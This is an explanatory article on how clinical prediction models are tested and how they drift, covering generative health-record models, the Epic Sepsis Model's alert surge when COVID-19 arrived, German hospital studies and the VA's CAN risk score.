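Suppose the program simulates 60 timelines to estimate the risk of a heart attack within two years. Three contain a heart attack, 52 reach two years without one, and five run out of tokens before that point. The program drops those five, so it estimates the risk as 3/55, or 5.5%.

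This method is coarse for rare events. With 60 timelines, the smallest nonzero risk it can estimate is 1/60, or 1.7%. Waxler and colleagues used 60 timelines to predict first diagnoses of six diseases whose actual two-year rates were all between 0.3% and 1.3%. If a patient's true risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance (0.99^60) that no timeline contains the event, making the estimate zero. For a 3% risk, such as the risk of a serious fall in the earlier example, the chance is 16%. Using more timelines improved the results, especially for these rare diseases, though the gains began to level off at around 64.

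### Realistic on average

To check whether the timelines were realistic, Waxler and colleagues simulated one year 25 times for each of 20,000 test patients. Only 0.011% of the largest model's diagnoses were nonexistent codes. When plotted, the simulated rates of diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures closely matched the real ones, from very rare events to very common ones.

The agreement is looser than it looks on the graph. For diagnoses, the typical error was a factor of about 1.9 (0.281 on a logarithmic scale). Rare diagnoses probably account for much of this, since their rates are hard to estimate from 20,000 people. Still, an error of that size in the rate of falls would be about as large as the doubling in the earlier example.

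The models' predictions of the number of visits were well calibrated. The researchers grouped patients by predicted probability and measured the average gap between prediction and outcome. For the largest model, the gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for emergency visits and 4 to 5 for office visits.

However, how the researchers selected patients limits what these checks can show. Each simulation started after the patient's last visit before 2022, so for patients who visit regularly, the simulated year probably fell mostly in 2021 and 2022, which the training records also cover. The researchers also required every patient to have another visit more than a year after the starting point, which excludes anyone who died during the simulated year, including from an accident or a virus.

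### Sudden and slow diseases

Waxler and colleagues also tested nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts whose symptoms overlap. For patients who eventually received one of these diagnoses, they estimated the 18-month risk of all nine diseases at several visits in the year before diagnosis. They made a final estimate at the start of the visit in which the diagnosis first appeared, before any of that visit's tests or diagnoses entered the record. They flagged any disease with an estimated risk of at least 10%.

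The model was barely better than chance at predicting acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, until the date of diagnosis. Even at the start of the visit when patients were diagnosed, its AUROC was only 0.594. The AUROC was 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease, 0.833 for chronic viral hepatitis and 0.818 for pancreatic cancer, and the model had flagged many patients with these three diseases much earlier.

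Gallstones and heavy drinking cause most acute pancreatitis, so it is not usually an external event. But as with a fall, the patient's record may contain no sign of when it will happen.

Doctors' testing may partly explain the contrast. Slow diseases often lead to months of blood tests and scans before a diagnosis, and those tests are in the model's input. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the early flags came before a doctor's suspicion or merely reflected it. The figures also apply only to a hard task, separating patients with one of the nine diseases from patients with the other eight.

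Patients were much easier to rank by their risk of some other sudden events. AUROC was 0.801 for first heart attacks within two years in the general population and 0.913 for crises in people with sickle cell disease. Over two years, a model only has to identify the people at high risk, not predict the date. The sickle cell test also included patients who had already had crises, and a previous crisis is probably a strong predictor of another.

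### The same pandemic on both sides of the test

Waxler and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of the patients to training and reserved the other 10% for testing. This kept test patients' records out of training, but both groups lived through the same years.

Suppose a test patient's history stops in December 2019 and the model has to simulate 2020. The training set contains 106 million other people, many with records from 2020. From these the model can learn how often a coronavirus infection or a switch to video appointments followed a similar history. The input also contains clues to the date, because each record opens with a token for the number of years between 1970 and the patient's first visit, in five-year steps, and the time tokens count forward from there. A hospital making the same forecast in December 2019 would have had no records from 2020 to learn from.

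A random split is a reasonable way to measure how well the model works for other patients from the same period. If a hospital retrains its model often and little changes, the result may be a good guide to performance in use. It doesn't show how the model would perform when a new shock affects many patients at once, because the training data already contain the shock that appears in the test data.

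Researchers could test that directly with a temporal split, by training Comet on records up to the end of 2019 and having it simulate 2020. Waxler and colleagues leave such tests to future work, but their data should allow them because they selected visits by date.

### A diagnosis without a code

A version of Comet trained only on records through 2019 would fail on COVID-19. The disease got its name in February 2020, so no record from 2019 could contain a code for it. A model can generate only the tokens in its vocabulary, so if the vocabulary has no way to express COVID-19, the diagnosis will not appear in any simulated timeline, however many are run.

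Adding the code to the vocabulary afterwards would not help without new training data. Training raises the probability of tokens that occur in the records, which pushes the probability of a token that never occurs close to zero.

The model could still generate older codes for conditions the virus causes, such as viral pneumonia and respiratory failure, but at roughly their 2019 rates. A useful temporal test would therefore score these codes separately from COVID-19 itself, for which recall would predictably be zero. The ratio of observed to expected pneumonia cases would show how far off the forecast of hospital demand was. The model would probably overpredict planned surgery wherever hospitals had cancelled operations.

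Public data make temporal tests harder. MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, but that amount differs between patients. Researchers can measure the gaps between one person's visits but cannot tell which patients were in hospital in the same week, so they cannot look for the effect of an epidemic wave or a short supply failure. They can still date records roughly by the switch between editions of the ICD, but splitting the data there would mix the passage of time with a change in every diagnosis code.

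*TEDDY* (Neeley, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on about 73 million diagnoses from 1.6 million patients at Texas Children's Hospital. The dataset records the time of each diagnosis only as the child's age in days, so it doesn't show whether a four-year-old was seen in 2014 or 2020. This is good for privacy, but it rules out any test by calendar year.

### Delphi-2M's partial test over time

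Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on a later period. They trained it on records up to 30 June 2020, skipped a year, and predicted diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022. Average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for predicting the next diagnosis in people left out of training. They report no substantial shift in diagnostic patterns over the follow-up period.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because predicting across a one-year gap is harder than predicting the next event. But the gap may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers tested predictions across gaps for people left out of training, AUROC was still 0.70 after ten years. However, they calculated AUROC differently in the two tests, so it is unclear how much of the drop, if any, came from the pandemic.

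The test is also a weak check on the effect of a shock. The training data include the first months of the pandemic in Britain, as well as earlier records from about four-fifths of the people in the later test. More importantly, AUROC measures only ranking, so it could have stayed at 0.69 even if patients had avoided their doctors and recorded diagnoses had dropped uniformly by a third.

Missed COVID-19 diagnoses could not have affected the score, because Delphi-2M's diagnoses come from the first 17 chapters of ICD-10 and COVID-19 is in chapter 22. The model forecasts more than 1,000 diseases, but it also leaves out injuries and external causes (chapters 19 and 20), so it cannot forecast a broken bone from a fall.

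Among the conditions it covers, the model seems to predict those with outside causes less well. *AI model predicts disease risks decades in advance*, from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where some of the team work, describes the model as less reliable for infectious diseases because they depend on unpredictable life events. Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* reports that the model worked best for conditions with a predictable progression.

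DKFZ lists septicaemia, or blood poisoning, among the diseases that suit the model, even though it is a complication of infection. This may be partly an artefact of the data. Shmatko and colleagues found that 93% of septicaemia diagnoses came from hospital records, which were not available for every participant and period. The model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital data. People who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, which explains some of that difference, but some of it only reflects which records the researchers could obtain.

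### One recall figure for old and new diagnoses

A test can also hide failures by giving credit for repeating what is already in the record. Weighted by how common each kind was, Qu and Färber's recall figures for repeated and novel diagnoses combine to:

0.282 × 0.646 + 0.718 × 0.084 ≈ 0.24

Very different models could have the same combined recall. The last two rows of this table are hypothetical:

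| | Recall, repeated | Recall, novel | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Horizons without a language model | 0.646 | 0.084 | 0.24 |
| A model that only repeats old diagnoses | 0.858 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A model equally good at both | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.24 |

The third model would be far more useful for early warning than the second, but the combined figure cannot be used to tell them apart. It also changes little when the model fails in the ways that matter most here. If Risk Horizons lost half its recall on novel diagnoses, the combined figure would fall only from 0.24 to 0.21. If 60% of diagnoses were repeats, perhaps because the patients had longer records, the combined figure would rise to 0.42 without any improvement in the model.

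Waxler and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Comet with a method that copies a patient's past events. They used PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between recall and precision (the share of predictions that come true). For diagnoses made during emergency visits, the largest model scored 0.450 and copying scored 0.106. Comet clearly does much more than copy, but Waxler and colleagues do not report separate scores for repeated and new diagnoses.

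The test also started after the patient had arrived, and the input included the reason for the visit if staff had recorded one. If that reason was a fall, the external event had already happened, and the model only had to predict what followed, such as an X-ray and a fracture diagnosis.

### Training a model to predict first diagnoses

A model can do well in training just by repeating a patient's chronic diseases. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts all the codes of a patient's next visit, using the records of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. To discourage repetition, the training gives a code less weight the more often it has already appeared in the patient's history.

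To measure the effect, they introduced the on-time rate. Among patients who develop a disease and whom the model flags at some point, it is the share flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis. For example, if 100 patients develop dementia and the model flags 60 of them, 15 on time, the on-time rate is 15/60, or 25%. The other 45 flags repeat a diagnosis already in the record.

For both dementia and pancreatic cancer, a stronger penalty on repeats raised the on-time rate but lowered overall precision and recall. A team that chose its model by overall scores would therefore tend to choose one that was worse at early warning.

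The on-time rate leaves out patients the model never flags. In the example, the model caught only 15 of 100 new cases in time. A model that flagged only one patient, on time, would have a rate of 100%. The share of all new cases caught in time would be more informative.

The successor model, from Gao and colleagues, keeps the penalty and was tested more strictly. The researchers removed every case in which the disease was already in the patient's history or appeared within a year of the forecast. They also checked that the model was not relying only on simple facts such as age and sex. For heart failure within two years in people aged 45 or over, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the best simple model based on demographics and the number of visits and codes. For first heart attacks across all ages, its AUROC was 0.79, so a sudden event can be partly predictable a year or more ahead.

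Gao and colleagues also trained three models that simulate timelines, as Comet does, on the same New York records. These models had an average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 over the seven diseases, against 0.78 for the next-visit model, and simulating 256 timelines instead of 64 did not close the gap. Comet may not have the same weakness, because it was trained on about a hundred times as many patients, and Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy improved with scale.

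Neither New York study used a temporal split. Both assigned patients at random, using records from 2013 to 2023, which include the pandemic. The studies separate new diagnoses from old ones, but they cannot show how the model would have performed in spring 2020 if it had not been trained on records from that spring.

### Three safeguards in a test on children

Neeley and colleagues designed their test for TEDDY, the model from Texas Children's Hospital, to remove three sources of inflated scores:

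- **Codes from the same visit.** Hospitals often record diagnoses by day, without an order. If a child receives codes for asthma and pneumonia on the same day, a model could use one to "predict" the other. TEDDY makes its forecast at the start of the visit, before any of that day's codes enter the input.
- **Age and sex.** A model can get a high AUROC for a disease of teenage girls just by ranking teenage girls above everyone else. The researchers compared each child who developed a condition only with children of the same sex and similar age.
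- **Repeated diagnoses.** They scored each condition only the first time it appeared in a child's record.

With all three in place, the median AUROC across 797 conditions was 0.72. Four other types of neural network, trained on the same records, had medians between 0.50 and 0.63. TEDDY's median was 0.76 in the month before the first diagnosis, 0.68 at six to twelve months, and 0.60 at more than two years. TEDDY predicted the rarest conditions at least as well as the common ones, whereas DKFZ describes Delphi-2M as less reliable for very rare diseases. Many rare childhood diseases are genetic or congenital, and perhaps the diagnoses that precede them are more distinctive.

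Scoring only first occurrences doesn't test how well a model predicts repeat illnesses. Degui Zhi, a bioinformatics researcher in Houston, told Scientific American that the number of times someone has had an illness matters for modelling their health. Delphi-2M's data do not include this number. TEDDY's input includes repeats and only its scoring leaves them out, which seems better. Forecasting a child's third emergency visit for asthma may still be useful, but that forecast should be scored separately.

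TEDDY's forecasts of when a child will return to hospital show how an average can hide errors even without repeated diagnoses. The predicted and actual average times to the next visit, capped at a year, differed by only three days because errors at different points largely cancelled out. Among children who returned, the median time to the next visit was 21 days, compared with 39 in the forecasts. After a year, 30% of children had not returned, whereas the model predicted 40%.

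### When only new diagnoses count

The effect of strict scoring is easiest to see in PatientTPP, a model for people who are overweight or obese. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained it on more than 400,000 patient histories. Their employer, Zephyr AI, sponsored the study. The researchers hid the last six events in each test patient's record, had the model predict six events, and checked whether it named serious diagnoses that were new to the patient. For comparison, they also made random guesses weighted by how common each event was.

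Average recall on new diagnoses was 10%. The results differed sharply between diseases:

| New diagnosis | Patients who received it | Predicted by PatientTPP | Predicted by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 952 | 252 (26%) | 14 |
| Chronic kidney disease, stages 1–4 | 1,410 | 260 (18%) | 20 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1,342 | 225 (17%) | 18 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 496 | 33 (7%) | 4 |
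| Acute kidney failure | 682 | 0 | 8 |
| Heart attack | 419 | 0 | 6 |
| Acute pancreatitis | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The model did not predict a heart attack for any of the 63,901 patients, although 419 had one. Random guessing predicted 397 heart attacks, close to the actual total, but only six were for patients who had one. As with falls on a ten-item list, other events were probably always more likely than a heart attack.

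Despite the zeros, the model had learned something about heart attacks, but the list of six events was too short to show it. When Flamholz and colleagues used the model's output in a separate formula for each outcome, they could rank patients by risk better than chance for every outcome they tested, including heart attacks, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.79.

A combined score would have hidden this. Most test patients received none of the serious diagnoses, and the model correctly predicted that for 98% of them. Overall recall is 81% if "no serious diagnosis" counts as an outcome, but only 11% across the serious diagnoses alone.

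### Accidents that never enter the score

Even the strictest of these tests provide almost no evidence about accidents. PatientTPP's vocabulary has 45 diagnoses, chosen for their relevance to obesity. Gao and colleagues scored seven diseases, and Waxler and colleagues tested a set of specific diseases and complications, but none of these was an injury.

Neeley and colleagues trained TEDDY on all 22 chapters of ICD-10 but scored only 16. They left out injuries, external causes and the special-purpose chapter that contains COVID-19, because they wanted to measure how well the model predicts diseases that arise within the child. That is a sensible aim, but a doctor who reads that the model covers 797 conditions "across the range of childhood illness" may not realise that these exclude injuries such as broken arms. TEDDY already calculates a probability for the excluded codes, so scoring them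 separately would require no new training.

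## Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model when COVID-19 reached them in early 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics reduces deaths, so hospitals want early warning.

### How the model raised an alert

Epic released the model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, the same type of formula as eFalls, fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and existing illnesses. The score runs from 0 to 100 and represents the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh headed the committee overseeing clinical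 AI at the university's hospital. Michigan sent an alert when a patient's score reached 6, and many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6.

A small increase in a patient's weighted total can cross a threshold this low. In a logistic regression, an increase of 0.43 raises the patient's risk from 4% to 6%. If fever and fast breathing together add that much, the patient triggers an alert whatever is causing the symptoms.

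The model was already weak before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of those hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, or about 6,900. Of the hospitalisations with an alert, 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

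Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

Part of the model's weakness came from how it was trained. Singh says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for its poor performance. A model built this way partly learns to detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used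 AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. The scores can therefore rise when doctors change their habits, even if patients are no sicker.

### Michigan pauses the alerts

Severe COVID-19 looked much like sepsis in the data this formula used. Many patients had fever, fast breathing and failing lungs. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care.

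Nurses at Michigan reported that the number of alerts had risen to a level that felt unsustainable. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

Singh co-wrote two differing accounts of the reason. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, blamed "spurious alerting" and said that dataset shift had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The 24-hospital study, published four months later, said more cautiously that dataset shift could have caused the increase, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

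To illustrate the change described in the letter, suppose a hospital normally has 100 patients with fever, 10 of whom have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 feverish patients with COVID-19 arrive, two of whom also have bacterial sepsis. The share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 10% to 6%, but the formula still gives fever the same weight. This probably happened to some extent, but the letter includes no count of false alerts.

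### What the alert counts can show

Wong and colleagues collected sepsis scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day. Because they applied the same rule at every hospital, the totals may differ from the number of alerts that staff saw.

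| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the daily average never went above 983, so 1,363 is well outside the normal range. The study's headline increase of 43% compares the third week before the first case with the third week after it. By the fifth week after, the last in the data, the increase was 58%.

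The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and patients who come in for those are usually less ill. In the extreme case where none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%, without any change in the model or in how ill the other patients were. This would account for about five points of the 11-percentage-point increase.

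The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. That figure is a minimum, because some of the missing patients would also have triggered alerts. If 5% of the 3,525 missing patients would have done so, their absence removed 176 alerts, and the number from sicker patients or false alarms rises to 586. Across the 24 hospitals, 410 alerts a day averages about 17 extra per hospital. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones.

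These counts also don't show how often patients with COVID-19 triggered alerts. Suppose they made up 2,000 of the 6,634 inpatients. If the other patients still triggered 953 alerts a day, as many as all inpatients had before, then about 20% of the COVID-19 patients triggered one each day. If the other patients triggered alerts at the old rate of 9.4%, then 46% of the COVID-19 patients did so each day.

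Above all, the study did not measure accuracy. Suppose 12% of alerts, or 114 a day, were correct before the pandemic, roughly as at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. If 164 of the 1,363 daily alerts after COVID-19 arrived were correct, the share was still 12%, and the model was working as well as before on a sicker group of patients. If the number of correct alerts stayed at 114, the share fell to 8%. The published counts fit both possibilities. Even if the share stayed at 12%, staff would have had 360 more false alerts a day to deal with, so the study is good evidence of a burden on staff.

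Some indirect evidence suggests that the model may have performed worse during the first wave. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The first wave replaced relatively healthy surgical patients with very ill ones, which may have had a similar effect within a single hospital.

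Accuracy for those weeks would be hard to measure because Sepsis-3, a definition widely used in research, relies on doctors' actions to identify a suspected infection. As Wong and colleagues applied it in 2026, a patient qualifies after a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, together with signs of organ dysfunction, which can include failing lungs. A patient with COVID-19 pneumonia who received antibiotics as a precaution could therefore count as a sepsis case without having any bacterial infection, and an alert for that patient would count as correct. A fair test would need clinicians to read the charts and record what kind of infection each patient had.

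### A plausible alert can start the wrong treatment

Bacteria cause most sepsis, but viruses can cause it too, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* explains. Some alerts for patients with COVID-19 were therefore correct. But many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections, so staff take blood cultures and consider antibiotics and fluids. Antibiotics do nothing against a virus, and too much fluid can worsen breathing in someone with damaged lungs.

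Three patients with COVID-19 could all have a score of 8. The first has also caught bacterial pneumonia and is developing sepsis, so the standard response may save their life. The second has organ failure caused by the virus alone, so the alert is correct, but the antibiotics it prompts will not help. The third has a fever and fast breathing but recovers without any organ damage, so the alert is wrong, though the symptoms fit sepsis. Telling these patients apart takes further tests, and sometimes days.

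Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement. This advice helps less when an error is plausible, because a doctor seeing a feverish, breathless patient might suspect sepsis too. The nurses at Michigan noticed the volume of alerts, which revealed a problem that no single alert would have. Hospitals can monitor that volume automatically, and researchers have since tested ways to detect shifts in the incoming data without waiting for outcomes. But a hospital can't tell from a rising count alone whether its model is failing or its patients are sicker.

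Michigan did not need to know whether the alerts had become less accurate before pausing them, because a pause can make sense whenever staff cannot respond to the alerts. Pausing also removes the correct alerts. That loss was probably modest for a model that had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases before the pandemic, though the 24-hospital study did not examine what happened to patients after the pause.

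### Two German hospitals without a surge

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the main counterexample. The researchers trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They used earlier years for training and later ones, up to 2021, for testing. They report no loss of performance and no surge in alerts during the pandemic.

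The sepsis results are below. The fourth column divides the share of stays with an alert by the share with sepsis.

| Hospital and year | Stays with sepsis | Stays with an alert | Alerts per sepsis case | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen, 2018 | 1.67% | 11.9% | 7.1 | 0.963 |
| Nürtingen, 2019 | 1.49% | 13.1% | 8.8 | 0.964 |
| Nürtingen, 2020 | 1.24% | 14.7% | 11.8 | 0.955 |
| Nürtingen, 2021 | 1.66% | 17.2% | 10.3 | 0.956 |
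| Bad Oeynhausen, 2019 | 3.70% | 12.8% | 3.5 | 0.974 |
| Bad Oeynhausen, 2020 | 3.86% | 12.5% | 3.2 | 0.981 |
| Bad Oeynhausen, 2021 | 3.89% | 12.8% | 3.3 | 0.984 |

Bad Oeynhausen was stable on every measure in the table. At Nürtingen, the ranking stayed stable, but the alert rate rose by 45% in three years while sepsis was no more common at the end than at the start. The rise began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably came from the growing number of observations in each patient's record. But the largest yearly increase was in 2021, so the pandemic may have contributed.

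Calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium at Nürtingen, and slightly for sepsis at Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The researchers suggest this may be because they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which change with coding habits, but kidney injury from laboratory values.

They also concluded from decision curve analysis that the drift did not make the models less useful. This method gives credit for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. With an alert threshold of t, the penalty for a false alert is t/(1 − t) of the credit for a correct one. The sepsis threshold at Nürtingen was 2.67%, so the penalty was about 1/36 of that credit. Five more false alerts per 100 stays, roughly the increase at Nürtingen, then count for no more than 0.14 missed cases. That may weigh the medical harm fairly, but it ignores whether nurses have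 time to respond. The same analysis might well have shown little wrong at Michigan in April 2020.

The simplest explanation for the missing surge is that the German figures are yearly. If the share of patients with an alert jumped from 9% to 21% for six weeks and then returned to normal, the average for the year would be (6 × 21 + 46 × 9)/52, or 10.4%. That is 1.4 percentage points above normal, about the same as the rise at Nürtingen between 2019 and 2020, so a surge like the American one could have happened there without standing out in the table.

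The way the German models were built may also have made them more robust. Epic trained its model on older data from other health systems, whereas Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained each of theirs on the hospital's own patients. They also removed predictors that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, so a change in doctors' behaviour would have had less effect on the scores.

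Their test was also easier. They judged each model at the end of the stay, when the record was complete, and counted an alert at any point as a success, even if it came after sepsis had begun. The AUROCs of about 0.96 are therefore not comparable with Epic's 0.63.

The pandemic may have affected the hospitals differently. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, another German study, notes that the early impact of COVID-19 and the official response to it varied between countries. A heart and diabetes centre may also have admitted relatively few patients with the virus.

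The American and German results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The 24-hospital study counted alerts each week without checking whether they were right, and the German study measured accuracy only by year. The German study is reasonable evidence that a locally trained model can, on average, keep ranking patients well through a pandemic. Neither study measured how accurate a sepsis model was during the worst weeks of the pandemic.

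### Epic's revised model

Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used the original model until November 2024, when it switched to a version Epic had released in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which did not exist when it developed the first model. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

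The new version performed better than the old one in the 2026 validation, in which Wong and colleagues compared both on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert from the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

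The model still produces many false alarms. At the same threshold, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. It also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the test at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

The results depend heavily on how researchers evaluate the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse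 faces when deciding whether to act on a particular alert.

None of these evaluations tested the new version during a sudden outside event like the arrival of COVID-19. The data in the two large studies run from August 2023 to March 2025, when COVID-19 was a familiar illness. Dutta and colleagues found no drift from week to week, but their study covered less than six months in 2024. Their hospitals had trained the model on records from early 2023, which would have included patients with COVID-19. The model has therefore probably learned something about how COVID-19 differs from bacterial sepsis, but it would not have had the chance to learn this about a new virus.

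## A veterans' risk score before and during the pandemic

The sepsis model drew attention because its alerts increased. The Care Assessment Need (CAN) score cannot cause such a surge. Each week the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) ranks its primary care patients by risk and gives each a CAN score from 0 to 99. A score of 90 or more marks roughly the riskiest tenth, so the number of high-risk patients stays about the same even if patients in general become sicker or healthier.

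In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed the score from 2016 to 2021 in 7.2 million veterans. The share of high-risk patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers link the change mainly to the pandemic, but their yearly figures suggest that much of it began earlier.

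### What the score predicts and how the VA uses it

CAN is a set of six models that estimate the risk of hospitalisation, of death, and of either one, over 90 days and over a year (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*). Kolla and colleagues studied the 90-day risk of hospitalisation or death. They used version 2.5, a logistic regression that the VA fitted to records from 2016 and introduced in January 2019.

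Clinicians use CAN to plan care for individual veterans, and managers use it to decide where to put services and facilities, according to Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*. The VA also uses it in quality measures, such as the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit.

Bhalla and Fawcett (2023), in *Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation*, list the inputs to the one-year scores. Some are clinical measurements, such as blood pressure and the level of albumin, a protein in the blood. Others count the care a patient received, such as office visits, chest X-rays, phone calls and days in hospital. These counts help predict outcomes in normal times because sick people generally use more care. But as with the sepsis model, the score can change when a patient's care changes and their health does not.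 Bhalla and Fawcett note that extra care may help a patient and still raise their score.

### Slow change and sudden shock

Kolla and colleagues took each veteran's last score of the year, every December from 2016 to 2020, and checked for a hospitalisation or death in the following 90 days. They recalculated all the scores with the same formula, so updates to the model cannot explain any change. They then made three comparisons:

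- December 2016 with December 2018, for slow change before the pandemic
- December 2019 with December 2020, for the onset of the pandemic
- December 2016 with December 2020, for both together.

The table gives the results for patients with a score of 90 or more. Positive predictive value is also called precision, and the true positive rate is also called recall. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score marked as high-risk.

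| December | Hospitalised or died | Average predicted risk | Observed ÷ expected | Positive predictive value | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 1.0 | 18.3% | 48% | 8.5% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 1.0 | 18.7% | 48% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 1.0 | 18.4% | 47% | 8.5% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 0.8 | 15.7% | 50% | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 0.8 | 14.3% | 48% | 8.8% |

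No measure changed significantly between 2016 and 2018. Over the whole period, precision fell by 4.0 percentage points and the false positive rate rose by about 0.3 points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this added 18,288 false positives, or about 4% of the roughly 470,000 in the final year. Between 2019 and 2020, precision fell by 1.4 points and recall by 2.2. The drop in recall corresponds to about 3,500 veterans whom the score would otherwise have identified. However, the drop could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 0.3 points.

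Several other measures did not show the change. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, though labeling no one high-risk would have been 97% accurate in 2020. Negative predictive value, the share of lower-risk patients who were not hospitalized and did not die, improved from 97.8% to 98.3%. AUROC was stable, but calibration worsened among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

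### Why precision fell

When a score always marks the same share of patients, precision depends on only two other things:

precision = recall × outcome rate ÷ share marked as high-risk

For 2016, this gives 0.484 × 3.76% ÷ 9.99%, or 18.2%. With the same recall and the 2020 outcome rate of 2.97%, it gives 14.4%, almost exactly the precision observed that year. Nearly all of the fall in precision therefore came from the drop in recorded hospitalisations and deaths, since the score picked out about the same share of them as before.

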